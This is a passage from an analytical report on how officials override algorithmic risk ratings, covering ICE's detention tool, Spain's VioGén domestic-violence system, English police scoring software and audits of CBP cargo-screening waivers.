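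Koulish and Calvo used a statistical method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to separate such effects from differences in how officers respond to similar cases. It accounts for the office, its caseload, the person's flight rating and the time until the nearest presidential election. The results for the versions in use around the two elections were:

| | Version 2.3 (2012–13) | Version 6.3 (2015–16) |
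|---|---|---|
| **Dissent, low danger rating** | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| **Dissent, high danger rating** | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| **Gap** | 14.9 points | 18.6 points |
| **Explained by measured differences** | 10.2 points | 8.7 points |
| **Attributed to punitive bias** | 4.7 points | 9.9 points |

So punitive bias accounts for about a third of the gap in the first version and about half in the second. These shares are uncertain because the method counts as bias whatever the other variables fail to explain, including any dissent by officers based on details in a person's file that the researchers did not have.

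The measure also does not distinguish dissent toward leniency from dissent toward harsher treatment. According to Koulish and Evans, the early versions of the tool recommended a bond even for people rated high on both danger and flight risk. An officer who refused the bond was making an upward override, but it counted as dissent in a high-rated case and made the officer look less punitive. That kind of dissent became impossible once the tool stopped recommending bonds, which may partly explain why dissent in high-rated cases fell from 17.8 to 1.7 percent. If so, the widening gap partly reflects a change in the rules.

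### Were the overrides political?

Koulish and Calvo argue that officers' politics influenced their dissent. Officers did have bad relations with the Obama administration. ICE agents sued it in 2012 over its enforcement policies, and the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president in September 2016.

Dissent fell from about 30 percent to just over 15 percent in the year after the 2012 election, and rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached. In the statistical model, punitive bias was greater closer to an election in both periods.

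The 2012 pattern is weak evidence because ICE was introducing the tool across the country at the time. Koulish and Calvo acknowledge that dissent may have fallen because officers got used to it. That can't explain the increase in 2016, when officers had been using the same version for more than a year. But the number of cases in each office rose as the election approached (its correlation with the number of days remaining was −0.85), so the effects of caseload and the election are hard to separate. The model's estimates for caseload are also unstable. A larger total caseload was associated with less punitive bias in the first period and more in the second.

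The union's endorsement is a sharper test because it happened on a single day, Monday, September 26, 2016. Officers dissented in 43.5 percent of cases with a low danger rating on Tuesday and 53.1 percent on Wednesday, compared with 26 percent over the surrounding 44 days. There were only about 115 such cases a day, so one unusual group of arrests could have moved the rate. The paper's regression for the same 44 days puts average dissent in these cases at 7.4 percent, and the paper does not explain why this differs from the 26 percent. The regression attributes 4.6 percentage points of dissent to the endorsement, with a standard error of 2.3, which is barely significant at the 5 percent level.

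In New York, the override rate for low danger ratings rose from about 15 percent in February 2017, the month after Trump's inauguration, to almost 40 percent in May. If officers had been overriding ratings to protest against President Obama, the rate should have fallen after he left office. The new homeland security secretary, John Kelly, had told staff in February to treat all immigration violations alike, regardless of criminal history or risk. Officers who refused to release low-risk people that spring may have been following his instructions, or they may have wanted to detain more people all along and now had permission.

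Instructions could also explain many of the earlier overrides. In its training materials, ICE told supervisors to override a recommendation that conflicted with their office's existing policy on detention and bond. A local rule against offering bond to some group could therefore produce thousands of upward overrides without any official judging the risk or expressing a political view. Koulish and Calvo's model allows for some offices being generally stricter, but a local rule that affected mainly low-rated people would still look like punitive bias.

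The American Immigration Council's *ICE's Computerized Detention Decision-Maker Can't Work Because of Mandatory Detention Laws* (2015) blames the law instead. Mandatory detention helps explain why officials accepted nearly every recommendation to detain, since in many cases they had no choice. It does not explain well why they refused bonds, because the software was supposed to identify mandatory cases before making its recommendation.

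Officials were also not mainly supplying facts that the tool lacked. The department lists relevant facts that the tool ignores. One of these, a threat to national security, would justify an upward override, but most of the others, such as having entered the country as a child or being eligible for legal status, favor release. If missing facts were the main cause of overrides, more overrides should have been downward.

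A shortage of beds should also have pushed officials toward release. In 2013 ICE had money for 34,000 beds and was tracking more than 1.8 million people in deportation proceedings. Fear of blame fits the records better. Officers disagreed more often with low danger ratings than with low flight-risk ratings, and a crime by someone they had released would cause them more trouble than a missed hearing.

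Officers' political preferences probably contributed to the upward overrides, especially in 2016, but the size of the effect is unknown because the data do not include those preferences. The best-documented cause of the refusals to offer bond is the instruction to follow local policy.

### When the tool stopped recommending release

On June 5, 2017, ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations. The department said it did so to align the process with an executive order that, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, called for an end to "catch and release". Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reported that the tool could still advise on bond, which contradicts the court declaration. The New York records support the declaration, as they contain no bond recommendations after 2015.

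Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the change to measure how much the tool influenced officials. He compared decisions shortly before and after June 5, a method called regression discontinuity in time. The people ICE arrested in early June were presumably much like those it had arrested in late May, so a sudden jump in outcomes on that date is likely to come from the new software rather than from Kelly's instructions, which were already months old. However, the method could not separate the software's effect from that of any separate order officers received the same day.

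Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. The tool now recommended detention in more than 90 percent of cases, and officers overrode these recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release someone.

Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations. The override rate for release recommendations was higher than the one third in the 2012–13 records, but the tool's rules had changed in between. In New York, ICE detained without bond 35 percent of the people rated low for both danger and flight in 2014, and 61 percent in 2016, when the tool still recommended release for this group.

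Hausman's study shows that the software changed what happened to people, but it can't show which decisions were right because it did not test whether the people ICE newly detained would have absconded or committed crimes. There is no reason to think that people had become more dangerous, so officers who accepted the new recommendations were not responding to evidence that they had. But if ICE meant to lower its threshold for detention, those officers were applying its policy as intended.

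### How the same officials could resist and defer

Officials rejected most of the software's release recommendations, but their decisions still changed when the software could no longer recommend release. The recommendations therefore influenced them, even though they did not simply trust the software.

Both habits make sense if officials have opinions of varying strength and overriding takes effort. At ICE, an officer who disagrees must write a reason and persuade a supervisor. Imagine 100 people whom the old tool would recommend releasing, and officers who override only when they feel strongly:

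| Officer's own view | People | If the tool recommends release | If the tool recommends detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly for detention | 60 | Detains (upward override) | Detains |
| Mildly for release | 30 | Releases | Detains |
| Strongly for release | 10 | Releases | Releases (downward override) |

The officers override 60 percent of the release recommendations and only 10 percent of the detention recommendations. When the tool switches from recommending release to recommending detention, releases fall from 40 to 10, although nobody has changed their mind. The 30 people in the middle row account for the difference.

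When ICE removed the tool's "release" recommendation, it also made the tool refer cases to supervisors two thirds less often, which may have mattered as much. In 2012–13, most releases had come from cases without a recommendation. An official who would have released someone when given no recommendation might not bother to overturn a recommendation to detain. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes ICE made to the flight-risk scores at the same time.

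ICE's chain of command probably strengthened the effect. Hausman suggests that officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain because they lack the independence of judges. Once supervisors began to overrule more releases, an officer had less reason to propose one.

Within a year, New York's detention policy no longer depended on the tool's recommendation, and officials were detaining almost everyone even when the tool left the choice to them. In 2018 the tool referred 440 people in New York to supervisors, and the office released or offered bond to only 52 people in total. Supervisors must therefore have detained at least 388 of the 440 (88 percent) without bond, compared with 42 percent of referred cases nationally in 2012–13.

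### Missing assessments and missing reasons

More recent records have large gaps. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarizes an inspector general's audit, released in June 2024, which found that ICE had not run the assessment for 43 percent of the people it detained in fiscal year 2022 and 33 percent in fiscal year 2023. In 2023, the Newark and New York offices completed every required assessment, while Denver completed about a quarter. Officers in areas with low completion rates, such as Houston, told the auditors that each office could follow its own practice. The office that oversaw the tool had disbanded in January 2017, and ICE had not assigned another to oversee it.

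Over the two years, the tool recommended detention for 339,478 people, and officials overrode it downward and released 11,754 of them, about 3.5 percent. In a sample of 266, the auditors found that 190 records, or 71 percent, did not sufficiently explain the release. This is a record-keeping failure and does not show whether the releases were mistakes. Only 328 of the people released had a high danger rating, while nearly all had a high flight rating. If the 2015 rules still applied, a high flight rating might mean little more than that the person had arrived recently.

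The tool's role in the detention policy of 2025 and 2026 is unclear. The audit's figures end in September 2023. ICE agreed to put an office in charge of the tool and to write a formal policy for its use. The inspector general has since closed the recommendation about the policy and lists the one about the office as open. A written policy does not show how many detainees are now assessed, whether the tool can once again recommend release, or how often officials override it.

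## Police use of risk ratings for violence and reoffending

ICE officials could override their tool in either direction. Spanish police use software to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner, and they may raise a rating but not lower it. The Spanish case therefore shows what happens when an agency forbids downgrades. Outside Spain, most of the evidence on how police use such ratings comes from interviews with very few people.

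### How VioGén rates a case

Spain's Interior Ministry launched the VioGén system in 2007. It covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025, it had handled more than 831,500 women's cases and 7,115,000 risk assessments, or eight to nine assessments per woman, according to the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) collects much of what outsiders know about the scoring. Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms, had no access to the software or its data and worked from the developers' publications. When a woman reports an assault, an officer marks each of 35 risk indicators on a form as present or absent. They include whether the threats or attacks have escalated in the past six months and whether the woman thinks the man could kill her. The officer can also draw on witnesses, documents and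 police databases.

Each indicator that is present adds its weight to a total, much as in CBP's cargo rules. For the fourth version of the form, the developers built and tested the formula on 3,907 cases from late 2015, which they followed until April 2016. They gave extra weight to 13 signs of extreme danger, such as death threats and the use of weapons. The software then converts the total into one of five tiers:

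| Tier | Total score (fourth version) | Share of active cases, 2021 | Next routine reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negligible** | Up to 9.4 | 45.3% | Not listed |
| **Low** | Up to 21.9 | 41.8% | Every 60 days |
| **Medium** | Up to 34.7 | 12.0% | Every 30 days |
| **High** | Up to 45.3 | 0.8% | Within 7 days |
| **Extreme** | Above 45.3 | 0.02% | Within 72 hours |

A single answer can change a woman's risk tier. In the fourth version, a mental disorder in the aggressor added 3 points, enough to move her from 20 points (low) to 23 (medium). An officer's judgment about whether the aggressor's behavior amounts to a disorder may therefore determine her tier.

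The protection a woman receives depends on her rating. Women with low ratings mainly get follow-up calls. Those with higher ratings may get patrols near their home, a place in a shelter and police monitoring of the aggressor. In extreme cases, police guard them around the clock. Prosecutors and judges also receive the rating, and a judge decides separately whether to issue a restraining order.

Police reassess the case with a second form, either on the schedule above or after a new incident. This form includes signs of improvement, such as the man keeping his distance or showing remorse, so the total score can fall. It also records how much danger the woman thinks she is in and whether the officer agrees.

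Since 2019 the software has also used the H-scale, a calculation that checks for signs that a case could end in homicide. It rechecks cases rated negligible, low or medium and automatically raises the rating of some. The developers reported that it detected 84 percent of the homicides in their data and correctly cleared 60 percent of the other cases, and that 19 percent of its warnings were right. Those figures imply that about one in ten of the cases they studied was a homicide. Among all women who report violence, the rate is about three in 10,000. If the H-scale had the same error rates in that group, only about one warning in 1,600 would be right.

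### An override that works in one direction

The ministry's manual for officers, Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), confirms that they may correct the automatic result upward ("al alza") when they have information that justifies it. It does not give them the power to correct it downward.

The rule reflects a judgment that underrating a woman's risk is worse than overrating it, because she may die if police underrate it, whereas overrating it gives her protection she does not need. But unneeded protection can harm other women when officers are scarce. In a 2024 New York Times investigation, republished by The Star, a police union said that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

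The rule also cannot stop officers from lowering a rating indirectly. An officer who doubts a woman's account can leave an indicator unmarked, or record on the second form that the man is remorseful. The software will then produce a lower rating, with no record of an override.

Officers reportedly keep the automatic rating about 95 percent of the time. Eticas takes this figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, which predates both the fourth version of the form and the H-scale. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also traces it to a 2014 study. Officials gave the New York Times much the same figure a decade later. If the one-way rule applied throughout, officers raised the rating in the other 5 percent of cases. None of these sources reports how many of those increases were correct.

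Eticas concludes from the 95 percent agreement rate that officers are handing their decisions over to the software. High agreement alone cannot establish this, and the rate is even harder to interpret because officers who think a rating is too high must leave it in place, which is recorded as agreement. ICE's override rates included disagreement in both directions, so they are not comparable with Spain's.

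Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, told the New York Times that people should state their own decision before they see the software's. That would help distinguish officers who agree with a rating from officers who defer to it. It might also improve their judgment, because in Green and Chen's follow-up experiment, people who made their own estimate before seeing the score did best.

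In at least one Spanish case, officers appear to have lowered the software's risk rating, a kind of override that is now forbidden. In September 2020 a national court held the Interior Ministry liable because the Civil Guard, one of Spain's national police forces, had poorly protected a woman who reported her husband. According to del Pozo Pérez (2023), the software rated her risk as low, and the officers recorded it as negligible without making further inquiries. The Star describes what seems to be the same case, from 2016, but in its account the software itself produced the negligible rating. If del Pozo Pérez is right, the officers who handled the report lowered the rating, not a supervisor, and they did so before the 2019 protocol that the manual explains. In The Star's account, the husband killed the woman about a month later, so the negligible rating was too low whether the software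 or the officers chose it.

### Killings after low ratings

The main outcome figures come from the ministry and from the New York Times, and each has a different denominator:

| What happened | Number or rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| A partner or former partner killed a woman after a VioGén assessment | 247 (0.03%) | About 814,000 women who reported violence since 2007 |
| The same killings | 247 (25%) | 990 women killed by partners or former partners since 2007 |
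| The killed woman had a negligible or low rating | 55 (56%) | 98 killings with published ratings |
| A woman rated low reported further harm | About 14% | All women rated low |
| A woman rated negligible reported further harm | About 8% | All women rated negligible |

The 98 ratings come from reports that a Spanish judicial agency published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. The ministry declined to release the ratings of all 247 women, so the other 149 ratings are unknown. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) says that 55 of the 247 women had low ratings, which would be correct only if none of the other 149 did.

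The 55 deaths show that VioGén and the officers who used it missed real danger, but the ratings still appear to have separated higher-risk cases from lower-risk ones. The two lowest tiers contained 87 percent of active cases in 2021 but accounted for only 56 percent of the 98 killings. By that comparison, a woman rated medium or higher was about five times as likely to be killed as a woman rated negligible or low. This is a rough estimate, because cases can change tier at each reassessment and the killings span more than a decade. Police also protect women in the higher tiers more closely, which may have prevented some deaths and made the ratings look less accurate than they were.

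It is much harder to say how often officers should have raised a rating. If the 98 killings are typical of all 247, and the tiers of 2021 are typical of the whole period, about 140 of roughly 700,000 women rated negligible or low were killed, or one in 5,000. Officers choosing at random would have had to raise about 5,000 ratings to protect one of them. They could have done better with useful evidence that the software ignored, but a list of deaths does not show what they knew at the time. It also leaves out women who came to no harm even though officers had similar worries about them.

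Further violence is a more useful measure than homicide because it is much more common. About one in seven women rated low reported being harmed again, and the true rate is probably higher because some women do not report a second attack. These ratings may still be accurate if the ministry uses "low" for women with a 14 percent risk of further harm, but in that case its threshold may be too high.

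Successful upward overrides would be hard to recognize even with complete data. Suppose an officer raises a woman's rating from low to high, and the patrols that follow deter her former husband from attacking her. The record will show a high rating and no attack, just as it would if the officer's concern had been unfounded. To measure the value of these overrides, researchers would need to compare women whose ratings officers raised with women who had the same score and similar circumstances but whose ratings officers did not raise.

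### The ministry's defense and the audit's criticism

The Interior Ministry is right that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, as the H-scale's figures illustrate. It also objects to judging VioGén by the ratings of women who were killed, because some died more than a year after their first assessment and others were killed by a different partner. This objection is weaker because police are supposed to reassess active cases, so a killing a year later may mean that they closed the case too early or missed a change in the danger.

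According to the government, repeat attacks have fallen from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent since VioGén began. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create the system, says there would be more violence without it. He may be right, but the fall does not prove it, because police practice, the law and women's willingness to report violence may all have changed since 2007. The government could not ethically have withheld protection from a comparison group to test this.

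AlgorithmWatch describes a study by López Ossorio and his colleagues that put the system's AUC between 0.658 and 0.8. AUC is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case that ends in new violence than to a randomly chosen case that does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The result supports using the ratings to set priorities, but it does not measure whether officers improve on them. Eticas complains that people involved in the system or with an interest in it have done most of the research, and that the ministry never took up Eticas's offer of a free, confidential audit.

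Eticas also found that the developers had set the thresholds partly to match the resources available for protection. It argues that the system therefore gives only as many extreme ratings as police have the resources to handle. The share of active cases rated medium or higher rose from about 6 percent in 2015 to 13 percent in 2021, which does not look like a fixed quota. But if resources influence the thresholds, a woman may get a low rating partly because other women seem to need protection more. A judge or officer who takes that rating to mean she is safe will underestimate her risk.

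The audit's own analysis of homicides is less convincing. Eticas examined 126 killings between 2009 and 2019 in which the woman had previously gone to the police. In 71 of them she had no protection order, and Eticas counts these as cases where VioGén failed to recognize danger. However, judges decide on protection orders, and the data contained no VioGén ratings. Eticas also says that the system gave lower ratings to women without children, but its evidence is that 6 of 21 such women had protection orders, compared with 48 of 100 women with children. With so few women in the first group, the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* is about 0.10), and it may reflect judges' decisions instead of the software's ratings.

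Eticas's interviews give better evidence of what can go wrong before the software calculates a rating. Eticas spoke to 31 women who had gone through VioGén and surveyed seven lawyers. More than 80 percent of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it in shock, straight after an attack. One said police in her own city refused her complaint, and she received a high rating only after she traveled to another city. The women came from a survivors' network, so they may not be typical, as Eticas acknowledges.

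Errors like these are hard for a reviewing officer to correct, because the same officer usually collects the answers. A woman in southern Spain told the New York Times that she repeatedly got low ratings because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything, and some of the officers knew her personally. Her rating rose to extreme after a specialist lawyer helped her. An officer who saw only her first answers would have had little reason to raise the low rating.

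### What VioGén 2 changed

The ministry has since replaced the system with VioGén 2, which went into use in October 2024, and a matching protocol took effect on July 1, 2025, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025). The protocol merges six earlier sets of instructions. It lists the protection that each tier requires, adds personal safety plans, and sets out special procedures for difficult cases, such as men who have abused several women. It also has explicit rules for closing a case and for keeping some cases under supervision. These rules matter because closing a case ends protection without anyone lowering a score.

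*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that the software can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk and that officers must enter more information about her. The first change acts like an automatic upward override of every case that would have fallen into the bottom tier, which held 45 percent of active cases in 2021. How much it helps depends on whether these women also get more protection or just the same phone calls as before.

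Sanz Gallardo argues that the overhaul gives officers more room for their own judgment. She cites the end of the "no risk" rating, fuller interviews, and personal protection plans with better coordination between agencies. These changes give officers more influence over what goes into the software and what happens afterward, but no new power to override the rating. Her evidence on officers' behavior is still the old 95 percent figure, which cannot show whether they now override ratings more often.

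### A low score in a Basque courtroom

Basque police use a different tool, the EPV-R, and send its result to the judge. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) studied its use through the experience of one judge. According to the paper, Basque police, like those using VioGén, may raise the result but not lower it. The study does not show how often officers raise it.

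In one case from 2018, a woman reported her former husband for stalking her and her daughter. He walked around their home and kept ringing the entryphone. He had previous complaints for domestic violence and had already been under a restraining order. The tool rated the risk as low, but the judge overrode it upward to high and ordered another restraining order. The paper does not report what the man did next, so it is impossible to tell which rating was more accurate.

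The judge could not find out how the tool had reached its rating. Nobody in the courtroom could say whether the rating already reflected the stalking, so the judge risked counting that evidence twice. The police form may also have gaps, which the tool can fill with average values without the judge knowing. A defense lawyer can cite a low rating as a reason to deny protection.

The original version of the tool, the EPV, had 20 yes-or-no questions, and a score of 10 or more counted as high risk. Its developers tested it on 1,081 reported cases, 269 of them severe. Valdivia and colleagues show what other thresholds would have done:

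| Threshold | Severe cases flagged | Severe cases missed | Less severe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 points (chosen)** | 129 | 140 | 151 |
| **6 points** | 224 | 45 | 444 |

Lowering the threshold to 6 would have caught 95 more severe cases and raised 293 more false alarms, about three for each additional case caught. The lower threshold is better if missing a severe case is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. With the threshold at 10, officers who never overrode the tool would have missed more than half of the severe cases, so it makes sense to let officers raise the tool's rating but not lower it. A major limitation is that the developers tested whether the tool could recognize violence that was already severe, which is easier than predicting future attacks. The revised tool scores some answers up to 3, and its developers did not publish equivalent error rates.

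### How officers in an English force use scores

In domestic abuse cases, British police use an equivalent of Spain's VioGén that AlgorithmWatch describes as essentially a paper checklist to help an officer get an idea of the situation. Unlike VioGén, such a checklist gives officers no calculated rating to override. Durham Constabulary had an early AI tool called HART to help with police bail decisions, but it was no longer in operation by 2022.

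*Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022) examines a medium-sized English police force whose software scores every suspect and convicted offender in its database. The software multiplies an estimate of the person's risk of reoffending by a harm score, which is the sum of fixed values for their past crimes. Murder counts for 100 and burglary for 40, so three burglaries add more than one murder. Officers can see the parts of the score and open the case files behind it.

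Marciniak interviewed seven people in 2018, including a chief inspector, a neighborhood sergeant and two officers who manage offenders. All were "power users" who had adopted the software early or used it heavily, so they probably liked it more than their colleagues did. Marciniak did not watch them make decisions. The interviews show what officers can do with a score, but can't be used to estimate how often they do it.

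The chief inspector gave the clearest example of a senior officer approving a downgrade. Police had arrested a woman, along with more than 20 other people, in a murder inquiry. They never charged her, but the arrest raised her score and put her on the force's most-wanted list. The chief inspector's team checked the records and took her off. The software is supposed to count only convictions and cases still before a court, so the score was wrong by its own rules and the override was justified. It is not reported whether she later committed a crime.

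Other high scores prompted officers to do more. In one case, police had visited two brothers after one threatened the other, and had seen nothing unusual. The incident later received a very high score, and a colleague brought it to the chief inspector, who read the young man's history and put stronger safeguards in place. In the chief inspector's account, no attack followed, possibly because of the safeguards.

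Officers also worried about people with low scores or none. A detective described a woman who received escalating threats before someone stabbed her. The software had given little warning because it had no history of offending to count. Offenders from outside the force's area could get scores that were too low for the same reason. The neighborhood sergeant kept track of people whose drug use and petty offenses mattered to residents, although their scores did not make them a priority. The score missed a real danger in the detective's case, while the sergeant was concerned with something other than what the software measures.

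Police did not act on many high scores because they lacked the staff. Working with one offender could take three to six months, but new names appeared near the top of the list every week or two. The chief inspector said there was no policy for choosing between them, so he relied on "gut instinct" and tried to manage perhaps the top one or two. Leaving the others unmanaged had the same effect as downgrading them, even if he believed every score.

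Fear of blame, however, gave police a reason to act on high scores. The chief inspector worried that after a serious crime someone would find a high score in the system and ask why police had ignored it. This resembles the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model for officials who go against the software. Officers could still set a score aside. If it was high only because of old offenses, they could look at the file, decide to do nothing and be able to show that they had considered it. The same fear can therefore lead to a careful check or to a quick entry made to protect the officer.

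Managers can also discourage staff from relying on software. Lauren Waardenburg and colleagues studied intelligence analysts in the Dutch police who used software that predicted where crime would occur. According to Marciniak's summary, the analysts largely abandoned the predictions because police managers wanted to know why an area needed attention. Unlike the officers in Selten and colleagues' experiment, these analysts had to justify the advice to somebody else. The predictions were about places, so abandoning them did not override anyone's risk rating.

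Some officials avoid open disagreement with a risk score by changing its inputs. Marciniak cites research by Gwen Robinson and by Kelly Hannah-Moffat and colleagues on staff who supervise offenders in Britain and Canada. The staff used their discretion over the data to get scores that matched their own judgment and to avoid what they saw as racial bias.

More recent British research has asked what people think of these tools rather than how they use them. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, brought together 15 police, 11 community representatives and four academics. All four groups that rated software for assessing individuals' risk of offending called it unacceptable. They objected to the idea itself as well as to how police might carry it out. Groups were more open to software that predicts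 who will become a victim, which three rated as a medium risk and two as unacceptable. Most participants were already involved in work on racial bias, so they do not represent the police in general. Jorgensen and colleagues also cite interviews with 40 Police Scotland staff, who disliked predictive risk assessment, but neither study measured overrides.

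## Audits of cargo and passenger screening

The English police officers whom Marciniak interviewed could take no action on a high score without recording a decision. CBP, however, requires US cargo officers either to examine a high-risk shipment or to record a waiver, so every downward override at that level should leave an entry that an auditor can count. Federal auditors who checked the entries found that officers had examined most high-risk shipments, but that the entries for the rest were often wrong.

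### How a shipment avoids examination

The real rule weights in CBP's Automated Targeting System are secret. In this invented case, the software places a shipment on hold if its weights add up to 70 points or more:

| Rule that applies | Weight |
|---|---|
| The shipper may match a name on a terrorist watchlist | 60 |
| An address is missing | 20 |
| The importer is new | 15 |
| **Total** | **95** |

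If a targeter confirms that the shipper is not the company on the watchlist, the 60 points for the match no longer apply. Only 35 remain, so a waiver corrects a mistake in the score. If the targeter has only found the missing address, 75 points remain and the team should still examine the container.

CBP policy allows waivers for an "articulable reason", which is a specific ground such as the false match, and for a "standard exception", which is a category on the policy's list. Both kinds of waiver override the score downward. CBP tells staff to use waivers for articulable reasons "judiciously", and a targeter and a manager decide that the score is wrong about one shipment. For standard exceptions, headquarters has already decided that the whole category can go through, so the targeter only has to recognize it.

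### What GAO found in the waiver records

For its 2015 audit, GAO analyzed five years of CBP data. On average, officers examined more than 90 percent of high-risk shipments, which made up under 1 percent of arrivals. The remaining high-risk shipments had either a waiver or no recorded outcome. CBP treats the exact numbers as sensitive, so GAO could not publish them.

CBP's counts included many shipments that did not need an examination. Some never came to the United States, because the carrier had deleted the bill of lading, the document that describes the goods and the voyage. Others reached the threshold only after they had left the port, when the importer filed customs entry documents. Together these made up 8 percent of the high-risk shipments CBP listed as waived and 48 percent of those it listed as neither examined nor waived.

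GAO also picked 80 shipments from fiscal year 2013 and went through them with staff at four targeting units:

| What had really happened | 40 logged as waived | 40 logged as neither examined nor waived |
|---|---|---|
| Officers waived the examination, as logged | 28 | – |
| Officers examined or waived the shipment, but the record was missing, wrong or unlinked | 3 | 12 |
| Officers neither examined nor waived it | 2 | 2 |
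| The score was not high when the shipment arrived | 5 | 16 |
| The shipment never came | 2 | 10 |

Of the 40 shipments logged as waived, 28 had actually been waived. Officers had examined three of the other 12 without recording the examinations, and staff at one unit blamed confusion over who was supposed to record them. Among the shipments logged as neither examined nor waived, five had proper records that the software had not linked to them.

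A researcher who took the log at face value would therefore overestimate how many shipments officers had downgraded. All 80 entries suggested that a high-risk shipment had gone through without an examination, but 33 of the shipments had never arrived or were not high risk when they did. Only four of the entries were true unanswered alerts. Ports also reported far fewer "gate outs", shipments that left with the alert still open, than the missing entries would imply.

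The 70 percent accuracy rate for waivers is not a national estimate, because GAO deliberately chose shipments that covered a variety of waiver reasons and some known faults in the data. It chose the four units because they appeared to waive the largest share of their high-risk shipments, but that ranking may have been wrong, given the errors GAO then found.

The recorded reasons were unreliable too. A 2007 memorandum told targeters to choose one particular menu option for every articulable reason and to explain the case in a comment. Some targeters did not know about the memorandum and chose other options, so neither GAO nor CBP could easily separate waivers based on a targeter's judgment from those that applied a standing category. CBP therefore did not know how often targeters were using their discretion, so it could not tell whether they were using it judiciously.

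CBP's policy named the categories but didn't define them, and each targeting unit worked out from experience what they meant. The real list is secret, but if one category were "household goods of low value", one unit might draw the line at $500 and another at $5,000. The first unit would then examine a $2,000 shipment that the second would waive. GAO warned that CBP might be waiving shipments it should examine and examining shipments it should waive.

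### Why CBP's own checks missed the problem

CBP already had a self-inspection program, in which port directors checked 10 to 20 shipments for each of three questions: whether officers had logged their findings, whether every high-risk shipment had been put on hold, and whether every one had been examined. None of the questions covered whether a waiver was justified.

CBP then calculated compliance by worksheet instead of by shipment. Suppose that 100 ports each check 20 shipments and seven of the 100 worksheets contain errors. CBP would report 93 percent compliance whether each of the seven had an error for one shipment (7 in 2,000) or for all 20 (140 in 2,000). A small port also counted as much as a large one, although the ports in GAO's four units ranged from about 146,000 arriving shipments a year to 4.4 million.

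The reported rate was above 93 percent in both 2011 and 2012, and the inspections led to only seven corrective actions nationwide. CBP took this as a reason to inspect every other year instead of every year.

### What the records can show about wrongful downgrades

A waiver can be wrongful because it breaks the rules or because it releases a dangerous container. An auditor can detect a breach of the rules from the file, by checking for an approval, a valid category and a reason that matches the facts, but someone has to open the container to find out whether it is dangerous. Nobody did this for the 28 genuine waivers in GAO's sample, so it is unknown whether any of them released a dangerous container.

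Opening a random sample of waived containers would help, but the sample would have to be large. At the hypothetical port described earlier, one flagged shipment in 625 is dangerous. If waived shipments were dangerous at the same rate, inspectors who opened 1,000 of them would have a 20 percent chance of finding no threats. They would have to open about 1,870 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Checking for ordinary contraband would be more practical because it is more common. If waived containers held it much less often than examined ones, the targeters would be choosing well, at least for that kind of risk.

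How much CBP loses by waiving an examination also depends on how well the score identifies threats. CBP has measured this with stand-ins for real threats, and GAO's 2012 report gives the results for the year to spring 2012. The software had rated as high risk 6.3 percent of the shipments with a stand-in and 3.6 percent of the examined shipments without one. A high-risk score therefore multiplied the odds of a stand-in by 1.75 (6.3 ÷ 3.6), whereas the equivalent figure at the hypothetical port is 160.

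The other 93.7 percent of the stand-ins were in shipments with low or medium scores. Officers found them by choosing to examine a shipment despite its score, or through random checks and local routines such as scanning every seventh container. These shipments accounted for most of the finds largely because officers examined many more of them, since they also made up about 96 percent of the examinations that found nothing. An examined high-risk shipment was almost twice as likely to contain a stand-in as an examined shipment with a lower score.

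The score may be better than this comparison suggests, because the comparison includes only examined shipments. Targeters pick out the low-scoring shipments that worry them, so the ones they examine are probably riskier than the ones they leave alone. The stand-ins may also be a poor guide to real threats. CBP had set no target for either rate and did not calculate them for 18 months after it introduced the 2011 version of the rules. In a more recent review, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had still not fully assessed how well its approach to securing ships and cargo works.

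### The Houston port review

Large differences between ports do not show up in national averages. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CBP's Houston Seaport Generally Complied with Cargo Examination Requirements* (2015) covers Houston, one of the largest container ports in the country. In fiscal year 2013, the port handled 7,192 high-risk shipments, not counting those in one category of standard exception. Officers left nearly 60 percent of them unexamined because a standard exception applied or the port director had waived the examination.

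That is about 4,300 shipments. GAO's figures imply that fewer than 11,600 high-risk shipments a year went unexamined nationwide. If the two audits counted the same way, more than a third of these passed through Houston.

Houston's officers were not necessarily lenient. The port serves the largest petrochemical complex in the United States, and GAO noted that the kinds of cargo a unit receives can affect how much it waives. If an exception covers something that Houston receives in large volumes, officers could waive most of their high-risk shipments and still be following the policy. Outsiders cannot check whether one does, because the inspector general removed the list of exceptions from the public version.

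The auditors drew a random sample of 382 medium-risk and high-risk shipments from 2011 to 2013. The software had placed every high-risk shipment on hold, and officers had carried out the required reviews. The sample included 141 downward overrides, of which 53 were port director waivers and 88 were standard exceptions. Officers had chosen a wrong reason for 19 of the waivers and no reason for two. For 44 of the exceptions, the menu did not include the right reason, so officers had to choose a wrong one. They also chose a wrong reason for 24 of the other 44. In all, 89 of the downward overrides (63 percent) had a wrong or missing reason.

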